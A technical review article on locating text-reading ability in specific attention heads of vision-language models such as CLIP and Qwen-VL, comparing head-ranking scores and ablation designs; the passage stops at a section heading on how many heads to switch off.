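# Localising capabilities to a few attention heads in vision-language models through ablation and masking

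## How vision-language models process images, and what it means to localise a capability

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes both images and text as input. Such models can name the objects in a photograph, describe a scene, find the thing a question refers to and read words that appear in the picture. They acquire these abilities in training, and no engineer assigns an ability to a particular part of the network, so researchers have to search for where an ability such as reading is located. A common method is to switch off a few of the model's attention heads, which are small units that move information from one place in the network to another, and check whether the ability disappears.

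This research covers two types of VLM. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images to text but cannot generate text. A generative VLM answers in words. A photograph of a street sign that reads MILL ROAD can illustrate how the two process images differently.

### The sign in CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of N pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N false ones.

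*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the steps of a vision transformer, the most studied type of image encoder. The encoder first cuts the photograph into square patches. In ViT-L/14, the image measures 224 by 224 pixels and each patch 14 by 14, giving 256 patches in a 16 by 16 grid. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the encoder adds a code for the patch's position to produce an image token. The M of MILL may well straddle two or three patches, so each letter may not have its own token. The encoder then adds one more vector, the class token, which corresponds to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

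All 257 tokens pass through 24 layers. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to the running vector at each position, called the residual stream, rather than overwriting it. Over the layers, the class token gathers information from the patches. The model uses only the class token's final vector, which a linear map projects into the space that images share with text.

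A user queries CLIP by supplying candidate sentences, such as "a photo of a street sign" and "a photo of a dog", and choosing the one whose vector is closest to the image's. The user can therefore detect reading only indirectly. If the model registers the letters MILL ROAD on the sign, the image vector shifts towards sentences that contain those words.

### The sign in a generative VLM

A generative VLM typically joins an image encoder to a language decoder through an adapter, which converts the encoder's vectors into a form the decoder can use. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image of 294 by 196 pixels, which is cut into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and yields 21 × 14 = 294 image tokens. In some models, the number of image tokens differs from the number of patches. The image tokens come first in the decoder's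 input, followed by the tokens of the user's question.

The decoder is a transformer too, with its own heads, MLPs and residual stream. At the last position in the sequence, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, the highest-scoring token becomes the next piece of the answer and is added to the input, and the process repeats. If MILL comes out first, the decoder computes the next token from the image, the question and the word MILL.

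Inside the decoder, attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. Anything the decoder takes from the sign has to pass through them, which is the main reason researchers look for reading there. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, traced the route for a simpler task, naming the main object in a picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an openly available VLM, image information went to the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn and to the last token before the answer, with hardly any going to the words of the question. When the researchers let image information reach only three of those tokens, about 98% of the logit remained. They did not test whether reading takes the same route.

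### What an attention head computes

For a head *h* that writes to position *t*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, write the output as

$$o_t^h = \sum_j \alpha_{tj}^h \, V_j^h \, W_O^h$$

The sum runs over every position *j* that the head can attend to. The attention weight α determines how much each position contributes, and for a given *t* the weights add up to 1. The value vector V is the content contributed by position *j*, computed from the residual stream there. The output matrix W maps the weighted sum of these vectors to the size of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the residual stream at *t*. Gandelsman and colleagues use the same expression for CLIP, with the value and output matrices multiplied into one and the class token as the receiving position.

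The formula separates where a head takes information from and what it passes on, and a map of attention weights shows only the first. A head might place nine tenths of its attention weight on the patches that show the M and still contribute nothing to reading, if its value and output matrices pass on the colour of the paint but not the shape of the letter.

Because the residual stream is a sum, one can remove a single head's term and run the rest of the model. In CLIP, one can also write the final image vector as a sum of separate contributions from heads, MLPs and the initial class token (ignoring a normalisation step). These terms include only direct contributions, so the term for a head in an early layer leaves out the indirect effects it has by changing the input to later layers.

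Even a small vision-language model can have hundreds of attention heads. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small generative VLM from Alibaba that appears repeatedly in this literature, has 336 heads in its decoder, with 12 in each of 28 layers. Its successor Qwen3-VL-2B has 448, and the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 has 384. Switching off the "top 20" heads of Qwen2-VL-2B therefore disables about 6% of them.

### Ablation and the brain lesion

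Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value while the model processes an input. If the model then does worse at a task, the component was contributing to it, provided the replacement value and control comparison were sensible. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalises this as an intervention that replaces the rule for computing a variable with a constant and leaves every other rule unchanged.

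Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare targeted ablation to the study of brain lesions, in which neuroscientists infer a region's function from what patients lose when it is damaged. Ablation has some advantages over lesion studies, since it disables exactly the chosen component and can be undone and repeated on the same model with the same photograph. But both methods are much less reliable for locating a function when a network holds information as a pattern spread over many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns, because damage to a few units then disturbs several functions at once.

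### Four things that "this head carries reading" can mean

In the simplest sense, localising reading to an attention head means showing that the head's activity correlates with reading. Huangfu and colleagues had several VLMs transcribe documents and counted how often a head's largest attention weight fell on the patches that showed the character being written. For CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues looked for the sentences that best captured how each head's output varied between images. For one head, these were "A photo with the letter V" and four similar sentences, and they labelled it "Letters". Such findings show what is present in a head, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the difference with block letters thrown into a pond. With the right apparatus, you could work out the word from the ripples, though the pond makes no use of it. Kim and colleagues found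 a similar gap in VLMs. In their object-naming task, there was no significant correlation between how much a head attended to the image and how much it contributed to the answer.

A stronger claim is that the head is necessary, meaning that reading fails without it. Ablation tests this directly. In GLM-OCR, a model built for transcription, Huangfu and colleagues ablated the heads they had found for tables, and the table transcription score fell by 0.903 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.032. This very large effect is for the whole set and does not establish that each head in it matters. Necessity also does not show that the heads do the reading, because a head that only tracked the decoder's position on the page would be just as necessary.

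Sufficiency is the claim that the heads alone support reading. This cannot be literally true of any head, because a head needs the image encoder to supply its input and the rest of the decoder to produce a word. A testable version is that the answer follows the content of these heads when everything else is held fixed. Huangfu and colleagues tested this in Qwen2-VL-2B with pairs of images that differed in a single character. They fed the heads the content of the other image's character and left the attention weights unchanged. In every pair the logits moved towards the other character, but never far enough to change what the model wrote. They concluded that the heads are not sufficient on their own.

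Specificity is the claim that the head serves reading and little else. The same study gives evidence against it. Of the 20 heads in Qwen2-VL-2B that scored highest on reading from images, between 13 and 17 (depending on whether the image held running text, tables or formulas) were also among the top 20 for copying a phrase from a long plain text with no image. The limited number of heads is another reason to doubt that each has a single job. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that a version of CLIP built on a different kind of encoder has few heads relative to the concepts it learns, so each head encodes several. Testing specificity requires measuring other tasks as well, ideally with a double dissociation.

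Demonstrating one of these four claims does not demonstrate another, although titles and abstracts tend to conflate them. If two heads can each supply the letters, either is sufficient but neither is necessary. A head that carries the user's question forward is necessary for reading the sign, but it is equally necessary for saying what colour the sign is, so it is not specific to reading.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the list of heads is complete. They used a scale on which the logit of the right answer is 0 when no head has access to the image and 1 when every head does. They first gave access only to a chosen set of heads and counted how many it took to raise the logit above 0.8. Then they cut off the chosen set, left all the other heads connected, and counted how many it took to push the logit below 0.2. The second number was much larger than the first, and the difference grew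 with the size of the model. A short list can therefore be enough to do the job and still omit many redundant heads that are also able to do it. Because only the path from the image was cut and the heads went on processing text as usual, a score above 0.8 shows that the set delivers enough of the image, but not that it could name the object without the other heads.

### A capability and a score on one test

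All of these claims are about "reading", but an experiment measures a score on a particular test, which can differ a good deal from the general ability. When Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on text in 2021 without any task-specific training, it scored 90.0% on photographs of single words, 88.4% on handwritten digits and 51.0% on house numbers. On the digits, a simple linear classifier working from raw pixels did better, at 92.5%. None of these scores alone measures CLIP's ability to read, and heads that matter for printed words may matter less for house numbers.

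Generative VLMs add a difficulty, because the language decoder can often supply a word that it did not get from the image. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested models on images of English documents and of random letter strings. Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed the English with 98.1% precision and the random letters with 46.9%. PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system that separates character recognition from language modelling, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. In a related test, DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses pages heavily, changed the misspelling "ayreadl" back to "already". Liang and colleagues treat this dependence on language as general among models that go straight from image to text, but its size varies widely in their results. MonkeyOCR-3B's precision fell far less than Qwen's, from 97.4% to 80.0%. Training also plays a part, as *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026)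 reports that teaching the image encoder to reconstruct its input cut the gap between meaningful and scrambled text from 29.3% to 15.3%.

Such a gap may not be due entirely to guesswork. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic text and compared five VLMs with two traditional systems. The median character error rate rose by 11 to 42 percentage points for the VLMs and by 3 to 6 for the traditional systems. That fits a decoder that repairs odd text, but as they note, it also fits one that finds unfamiliar letter sequences hard. For the Greek text, they then removed the image and measured how probable each wrong word remained. Similar mistakes had different origins in the two models they compared. Wrong but fluent words depended on the image less than confusions of similar letters did in olmOCR-2-7B, but more in Qwen3-VL-8B.

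An ablation score can understate or overstate the damage to reading. Even with every head that brings in the letters on the sign switched off, a decoder that has somehow produced MILL may still add ROAD, because street names often end that way. The score would then understate the damage. It can overstate the damage if the ablation impairs the decoder's ability to follow the question or to stop after two words, while the letters still arrive intact. Testing with random letter strings largely rules out the first error. Guarding against the second requires a comparison task with the same form of answer but nothing to read.

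## Ranking heads by what they attend to and what they output

A VLM with a few hundred attention heads has too many possible sets of 20 heads to ablate each one. Researchers therefore score every head while the model runs normally, rank the heads, and ablate only the top-ranked ones. Most scores use attention weights, and a few use what the head writes to the residual stream. The same head can rank high on one score and low on another, so the choice of score affects which heads researchers identify as responsible for reading.

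### From copied text to text in images

The most influential score comes from research on language models without vision. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asked a question that only the needle answers. Each time the model writes a token *w* that occurs in the needle *k*, they check which input position has the head's largest attention weight. If that position lies in the needle and holds the same token *w*, the head has copied it. With $g_h$ as the set of tokens that head *h* copied,

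$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and classed heads that averaged above 0.1 as retrieval heads. Between 3 and 6% of heads qualified, and 45 to 73% scored zero. The measure is still in use, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) restates it nearly unchanged.

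An image contains no text tokens to compare with *w*, so Baek and colleagues replaced the matching token with a matching place. They rendered the haystack as 2 to 12 images and drew a box around each character of the answer. A patch enters the evidence set *E* if its intersection over union with any of these boxes (the area they share, divided by the area they cover together) is above 0.1. The OCR score is then the share of answer tokens for which the head's largest attention weight falls on an evidence patch:

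$$\text{OCR score}(h) = \frac{|\{w \in k : \arg\max_j a_j^h(w) \in E\}|}{|k|}$$

Here $a_j^h(w)$ is the weight that head *h* places on position *j* while the model writes *w*.

Suppose the images contain the sentence "the passkey is 7394", each digit has a patch to itself, and the model answers correctly with one token per digit. One head might behave like this:

| Digit being written | Position with the head's largest weight | Hit |
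|---|---|---|
| 7 | Patch showing the 7 | Yes |
| 3 | Patch showing the 3 | Yes |
| 9 | First token of the input | No |
| 4 | Patch showing the 9 | Yes |

The head scores 3/4. The last row counts as a hit even though the head attended to the wrong digit, because *E* pools the patches of the whole answer. If the model had written 7384, no head would have scored a hit for the 8, because 8 is not in the answer.

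Baek and colleagues ran 1,200 instances, a mixture of passkeys and needle sentences. To count as an OCR head, a head must score above 0.1 in at least 120 instances and average above 0.1 over all 1,200. On a four-digit passkey, one hit scores 0.25. If every instance were a passkey, a head with one hit in each of 120 instances would meet the first requirement, but its average would be only 0.025. To meet the second, it would need one hit in more than 480 instances, or all four in more than 120. On passkeys, any head that meets the average requirement therefore also meets the first, so the minimum of 120 instances can exclude a head only when answers are longer.

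The overlap rule can exclude every patch in a large letter. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels that lies entirely inside a letter's box passes only if the box is smaller than 1,960 square pixels, or about 44 pixels each way. This doesn't affect rendered documents, but on a shop sign that fills the photograph, no patch would count as evidence.

### What the OCR score found

Baek and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL and InternVL2, another family of generative VLMs, use more heads to read from images than to retrieve from text. On average, 91.3% more heads scored above 0.1 when the haystack was an image. This result depends on the threshold, because 192% more heads scored between 0.01 and 0.1 for text than for images. In the language models that Wu and colleagues studied, 25 to 52% of heads scored above zero but below 0.1, many more than scored above 0.1. If VLMs are similar, a threshold of 0.01 would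 probably have led to the opposite conclusion.

They also found that OCR heads are active more steadily than retrieval heads. They compared each head's average score with its activation frequency, the share of instances in which it scores on at least one token. A head that always retrieves the 7 and never the other three digits has a frequency of 1 but an average of 0.25. The gap was wide for retrieval heads, which means that many of them respond to only some tokens or contexts, and small for OCR heads.

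The scoring rule may partly explain both findings. A head scores on text only if it attends to the token the model is writing, whereas on an image it can attend to any character of the answer. If a head's attention stayed on one digit while the model wrote a four-digit answer, it would score 0.25 on text and 1.0 on the image, where the gap between frequency and average would disappear. Pooling the evidence therefore makes heads look more numerous and steadier than the text rule would.

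The top-ranked heads can also change with context length, even if heads activate steadily. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked heads with a different score, explained below, and compared the top 5% at context lengths of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens in six VLMs. For text rendered as an image, 76% of the top heads were the same at both lengths. This was the highest overlap among the four tasks, so reading heads are comparatively stable. The lowest was 60%, for finding one image inside another.

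Baek and colleagues replaced the passkey with a single character and listed the five highest-scoring heads in Qwen2-VL-7B for each digit and letter. The characters 1 and i shared four of their five heads, and 9, g and q shared three. They attribute this overlap to the image encoder, which would produce similar vectors for similar shapes and so activate the same decoder heads. However, two of the shared heads, one in layer 3 and one in layer 14, appear in both groups, even though a 1 looks nothing like a g. Those two are more likely to be general reading heads, which would leave two heads specific to 1 and i and one specific to 9, g and q.

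### Other attention scores for generative models

A passkey is a short answer to a question, whereas transcription requires the model to find a new piece of the image for every token. Huangfu and colleagues adapted the score to whole documents and made it stricter. Each token has its own evidence set, containing only the patches that show its characters, which removes the pooling problem. A token is eligible only if it lies entirely within a stretch where the model's output matches the reference exactly, and table markup does not count. With $C_i^h$ as the number of hits on document *i* and $G_i$ as the number of tokens in its reference text, the score over *N* documents is

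$$\bar{s}^h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{C_i^h}{G_i}$$

They kept the two thresholds of 0.1. For each of three models and three kinds of content, they ranked heads separately on two sets of 160 examples. The rankings changed little between the two sets of examples, and the two top-20 lists always shared at least 19 heads.

Because $G_i$ includes the tokens the model got wrong, the model's accuracy limits every head's score. If a model transcribes only 60% of a page correctly, even a head that always attends to the right patch can score no more than about 0.6. This matters little for ranking heads within a model, but it affects comparisons of head counts between models. After extra OCR training, the number of Qwen2-VL-2B heads that passed both thresholds on tables rose from 16 to 20. The training also raised the table transcription score from 0.613 to 0.842, so some of the new heads may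 have passed only because more tokens became eligible.

Li and colleagues dropped the requirement that a head's largest weight be on the evidence, and with it any dependence on the answer. They add up all the attention that flows from the tokens of the question *q* to the evidence:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\sum_{j \in E} A^h_{t \to j}$$

where $A^h_{t \to j}$ is the weight that head *h* at question token *t* places on evidence token *j*. Some positions attract attention whatever the question, so they compute the same sum with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract it. A head keeps a high score only if the question itself draws its attention to the evidence. This works for evidence of any kind, including photographs. The drawback is that it examines the question tokens and not the moment of writing. A model that read text by the route LLaVA-1.5-7B used for naming objects, which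 largely bypassed the question's words, would have its most useful heads in places this score does not cover.

In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) define a simpler measure, the selectivity ratio, as a head's attention to text regions divided by its attention to the background. Of the 720 heads they counted in Qwen3-VL-4B, 93 had a ratio above 1.0, with a cluster in layers 17 to 24 of 36. The meaning of a 1.0 ratio depends on whether attention is summed over each region or averaged per patch. If text covers a twentieth of the picture, a head that spreads its attention evenly has a ratio of about 0.05 when attention is summed and 1.0 when it is averaged. Neither version measures how much attention the head gives the image in total, so a head with 98% of its attention on the user's question could still rank near the top because of how it distributes the remaining 2%.

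### Scoring what a head writes

All of these measures use only the attention weights. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, instead measured whether a head's output contains the word. They placed random English words on 1,024 photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and recorded each head's output $z_i^h$ at the last position before the answer. They then applied the logit lens, a technique that converts an internal vector into word probabilities as though it were the model's final state:

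$$s(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{softmax}\left(W_U \, \text{norm}(W_O^h z_i^h)\right)[w_i]$$

Here $W_O^h$ is the head's output matrix, "norm" is the model's final normalisation, and $W_U$ maps the final state to a logit for each vocabulary token. The score is the resulting probability of the correct word $w_i$, averaged over all images.

A head that attends to the word but passes on only the colour of the paint scores close to zero. This is an advantage over attention scores, but the measure has limitations. It covers only words that form a single token. It also detects only content that is already in the form of the output vocabulary, so a head that delivers letter shapes for later layers to assemble into a word gets a low score. This may be partly why the high-scoring heads are concentrated in late layers. Because the normalisation rescales every vector to a standard size, the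 score reflects the direction of a head's output much more than its strength. A head whose output is too weak to affect the answer can therefore score as high as one that determines it.

The choice of test images also matters. Feucht and colleagues used photographs as backgrounds because Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed about 90% of the words on photographs but only 7% and 5%, respectively, on plain white.

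### Scores for CLIP

Because CLIP writes no answer, researchers score its heads at the class token instead. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, added text to 10,000 photographs that had contained little or none and calculated a Typographic Attention Score:

$$T_h = \sum_{x} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t^h(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t^h(x)}$$

For each image *x*, this is the share of the class token's attention to image tokens that goes to the ones showing text. In the smallest model, ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all in the second half of the layers. Hufe and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the added word from the class token at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy began to climb steeply only after the layers with high-scoring heads, which supports the idea that these heads add information about the text to the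 class token.

The text was always at the bottom centre of the image, in the lowest two rows of patches, so a head that attends to the bottom of every image, with or without text, would also score well. Moving the text, or subtracting the score for the same photographs without text, would distinguish these heads from those that attend to the text itself.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, look at content as well as attention. For the last fifth of CLIP's layers, they train a sparse dictionary, a small network that breaks each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any image. They score each feature in two ways and average the scores across each head's features.

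The Clarity Score uses the *N* images that activate a feature *c* most strongly. It is the average cosine similarity between their CLIP image vectors *e*:

$$CS(c) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A feature that responds to mallards gets a high score because its top images are all of mallards. The score is low for a feature that responds to writing, since its top images might be as varied as a book cover, a bottle and a watermarked landscape. Low-scoring heads are therefore the candidates for reading text, and finding them doesn't require labelling the images or marking where the text is.

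For the Text Attribution Score, they add a word in a strip along a random side of the image, which avoids the fixed position in *Dyslexify*. Let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to token *j*, and $g_j$ the amount of feature *c* in that token's value vector. The head's total for the feature is $b_c = \sum_j a_j g_j$. A small increase in the raw attention score $s_j$ (the number from which the model computes the weight $a_j$) changes this total at the rate

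$$\frac{\partial b_c}{\partial s_j} = a_j (g_j - b_c)$$

The rate is positive only if the token holds more of the feature than the head's weighted average. Suppose that average is 2 and a text patch has an attention weight of 0.2. If the patch's value is 5, the rate is 0.6. If its value is 1, the rate is −0.2. Negative rates are set to zero, so attention alone does not raise the score. TAS is the average of the positive rates over the text patches, and the normalised version, nTAS, divides TAS by the sum of TAS and the same average over the other patches.

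The two scores use different information but largely agree on which heads in the late layers handle text. In early layers, their correlation fluctuates around zero. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the scores depend on the text being readable. When they replaced the words with scrambled glyphs, the nTAS ranking hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original) and changed moderately in the larger ViT-H/14 (0.79). The high-scoring heads evidently respond to anything that looks like writing, so a high nTAS does not show that a head distinguishes between words such as MILL and MALL.

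A different weakness of the Clarity Score is that it rises when the scoring images share a small vocabulary, because CLIP gives similar vectors to images that contain the same word. With only five different words in the set, the Clarity ranking for ViT-H/14 lost all correlation with the heads' actual effect on classification. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without language, preserved the ranking's predictive value.

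### Why rankings disagree

Attention weights do not show what a head passes on. Huangfu and colleagues studied a head in MinerU2.5, a document transcription model. They found that when the model transcribed the α in a formula, 75.6% of the head's attention to the image was on the patches showing that symbol, yet switching off that head alone changed only details of spacing and notation.

Attention sinks also make heads harder to rank. A sink is a token, often the first in the input, that receives a lot of attention although it carries little information. A decoder head might put 0.5 of its attention on the first token, 0.3 on the letters and 0.2 on the rest of the image. Its largest weight is on the sink, so its OCR score is zero. Its selectivity ratio (on totals) is 1.5, which puts it among the text-selective heads. If it attended in the same way from the question tokens, its summed attention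 would be 0.3, before the correction for the "N/A" question.

In CLIP the distortion is in the opposite direction. A head might place 95% of the class token's attention on the class token itself, 4% on text and 1% elsewhere. Because the Typographic Attention Score excludes the class token's attention to itself, this head scores 0.8 even though it attends very little to text. This omission could be serious, because attention to a sink may show when a head is idle. Hufe and colleagues found that how much their selected heads use the class token as a sink depends on whether the image contains text. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that when language models invented an answer, their retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token.

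Different scores can also favour heads at different depths. An early head that moves letter shapes to the last position would rank high on the OCR score and low on the logit lens, while a late head that copies the finished word from another text position would do the reverse. The published lists are consistent with this. The heads that Baek and colleagues found for single characters include some in layers 2 and 3 of 28, whereas those that Feucht and colleagues found are mostly in late layers. But the two groups studied different models, so a fair comparison would apply both scores to the same model.

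The OCR score and its transcription version count only correct output, which weights the ranking towards text that is easy for the model to read. A head that matters mainly for blurred or unusual characters has fewer chances to score, and a head that causes misreadings gets no hits for them. A head can also get a hit for attending to the right patch when the decoder correctly guessed the word from the preceding ones, though random passkeys largely avoid this problem.

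The cut-offs are conventions too. Researchers took the 0.1 threshold from text retrieval and reused it for passkeys in images, then for full transcription. Other groups take the top 5% of heads, the top 10%, or all heads more than two standard deviations above the mean. The number of reading heads reported for a model, whether 20 or 90, therefore depends on the rule as well as the model.

The most direct way to check a ranking is to suppress each head and see whether its rank predicts the effect. Liu and colleagues did this for CLIP's late heads, measuring how far suppressing each one restored the correct classification of images with misleading text. The Clarity ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with this effect in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14. For nTAS the figures were 0.57 and 0.35, slightly below those for a plain gradient ratio that needs no dictionary (0.65 and 0.40). The scores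 are therefore a reasonable guide to which heads to test in the smaller model but a rather weak one in the larger. Suppressing heads one at a time is also an imperfect test, because a head will seem unimportant if others can replace it, however much information about text it normally carries.

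## How ablation and masking tests are designed

A ranked list of heads is weak evidence about a capability until researchers disable the heads and measure what the model can no longer do. Some choices in the design of that test can change the result by more than the effect under study. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) listed six choices that researchers make when they test circuits, the parts of a network that they believe carry out a task. These include the replacement value, the token positions and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same combination of choices. In their view, a circuit's score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

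### The replacement value

The simplest way to ablate a head is to replace its output with zeros. However, a head may add much the same large vector to the residual stream whatever the input, and the later layers adapt to that vector during training. Removing it can put the residual stream in a state that never occurred in training.

To see how the alternatives differ, suppose a head outputs three numbers. The first is an offset that is always 5. The second is 1 if the image contains text and 0 otherwise. The third is a code for the word, which is 1 for MILL, −1 for MALL and 0 if there is no text. The input image shows a sign that reads MILL.

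| Replacement | Offset | Text present | Word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal output) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over images of both words | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean over photographs without text | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output from an image of MALL | 5 | 1 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes both the word and the offset, so the loss of either could explain any damage. The mean over text images removes only the word. As Miller and colleagues point out, averaging deletes the information that varies across a set of inputs and preserves what is constant. If every image contains text, the mean preserves the signal that text is present, and a test of whether the head detects writing would give a false negative. A mean over photographs without text removes both signals. The right choice depends on whether the claim is about recognising words or detecting writing. If researchers average each position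 separately and the text is always at the bottom of the image, the mean also preserves the text's location.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, uses a matched input instead, such as a sign reading MALL ROAD when the original reads MILL ROAD. Both methods keep the output within its normal range, but they can give later layers false evidence, in this case for MALL. Counterfactual ablation also misses heads that respond only to what the two inputs share, such as a head that reads only ROAD. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a similar problem with computer code. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so swapping activations between them missed the part of the network that copied the name.

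Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement itself, either because it makes the model treat the input as a different one or because it conflicts with the rest of the network's activity. Only deletion shows how much the component matters. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least harm:

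$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

$M(x)$ is the intact model's output for input *x*, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. The constant $a^*$ does the least average damage, as measured by $\mathcal{L}$. In practice, gradient descent searches for $a^*$, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than $a^*$, because a random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, which cannot be lower than the minimum.

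They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing. Comparing a set of heads with random heads cancels some of this error, because ablating random heads causes spoofing too, but some error remains if the chosen heads have unusually large outputs.

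Optimal ablation has the same limitation as mean ablation. If researchers fit the constant only on images containing text, it will probably still encode the presence of text. It could even bias the model's output toward a word that is common in the set.

### How much the replacement value matters

According to Li and Janson, two 2024 guides (Zhang and Nanda; Heimersheim and Nanda) recommended counterfactual ablation. Later comparisons of ablation methods on more models have had mixed results. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits by swapping in activations from altered prompts, then tested them with mean ablation. On a code documentation task, the circuits for Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one for Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

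Other studies found that the choice of replacement value made almost no difference. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran their main tests on five language models with both zero and mean ablation, and the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads behind this behaviour restored ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt.

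The disagreement may come from how much of the network each test disables. *Circuit Condensation* tested circuits with everything else ablated, and its results are consistent with sensitivity that grows with the number of ablated connections. The two studies that found agreement ablated only a chosen set. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that scores from keeping only the selected heads varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. If this explanation is right, switching off 20 of a model's 336 heads is a safer test than switching off the other 316, and claims that the selected heads are sufficient are more fragile than claims that they are necessary.

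Small effects are also sensitive to the choice of ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying rare and common tokens from five language models and tested whether the connections found only for one frequency band helped that band most. They found a small but statistically significant advantage under resampling. It was no longer significant under zero or mean ablation, and they concluded that it was an artefact of resampling. There is some room for doubt, because zero ablation reduced the larger models to near chance, where no advantage could show. Under mean ablation, the advantage in the three largest models was bigger than under resampling (0.05 to 0.07 accuracy points, against 0.02 to 0.03), but too noisy to reach significance.

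All of these comparisons used text-only language models. A result about reading heads in a VLM might not hold with a different replacement value, and repeating the main test with a second value takes little compute.

### Where to intervene

The broadest option is to replace a head's whole output at every position. This disables everything the head does, including any processing of the question or the words generated so far. A fall in the reading score could therefore mean that the model no longer follows the instruction.

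A narrower option, attention knockout, stops the head from attending to the image but not to the text. The usual method adds minus infinity to the raw attention scores for the image tokens, which sets their attention weights to zero. Because the weights must add up to 1, the other positions then receive more. A head that had placed 0.5 of its attention on the first token, 0.3 on the letters and 0.2 on the rest of the image would now place all of it on the first token. It would lose the letters, but it would also write twice as much of the first token's content. Kim and colleagues replaced the image tokens' value vectors and keys (the vectors that determine how much attention a token attracts) with averages instead of zeros, which real image tokens never resemble.

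Researchers can also limit the ablation to certain receiving positions. Huangfu and colleagues zeroed each head's output only at the positions where the model was writing its answer. The model still processed the image and the prompt normally, so any drop in performance could not come from a misunderstood instruction. But this test misses any information a head moves from the image to the prompt before the answer begins. In the object-naming task that Kim and colleagues studied, for example, intervening only at the last token before the answer would not have blocked the information that passes through the tokens marking the start of the model's turn.

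In CLIP, the comparable option is to change what a head writes to the class token without changing what it writes to the image tokens. This leaves patch processing intact, but it tests only the head's direct contribution to the class token, so a head that passes letter shapes from one patch to another would appear to play no part in reading.

An even narrower test targets individual connections between components. Makou and colleagues ablated everything in the network except the core connections shared by all of their circuits for a model, and accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. When they kept every outgoing connection of the same components, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. If a test keeps whole heads intact, its accuracy therefore reflects everything else those heads do as well as the proposed mechanism.

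### How many heads to switch off

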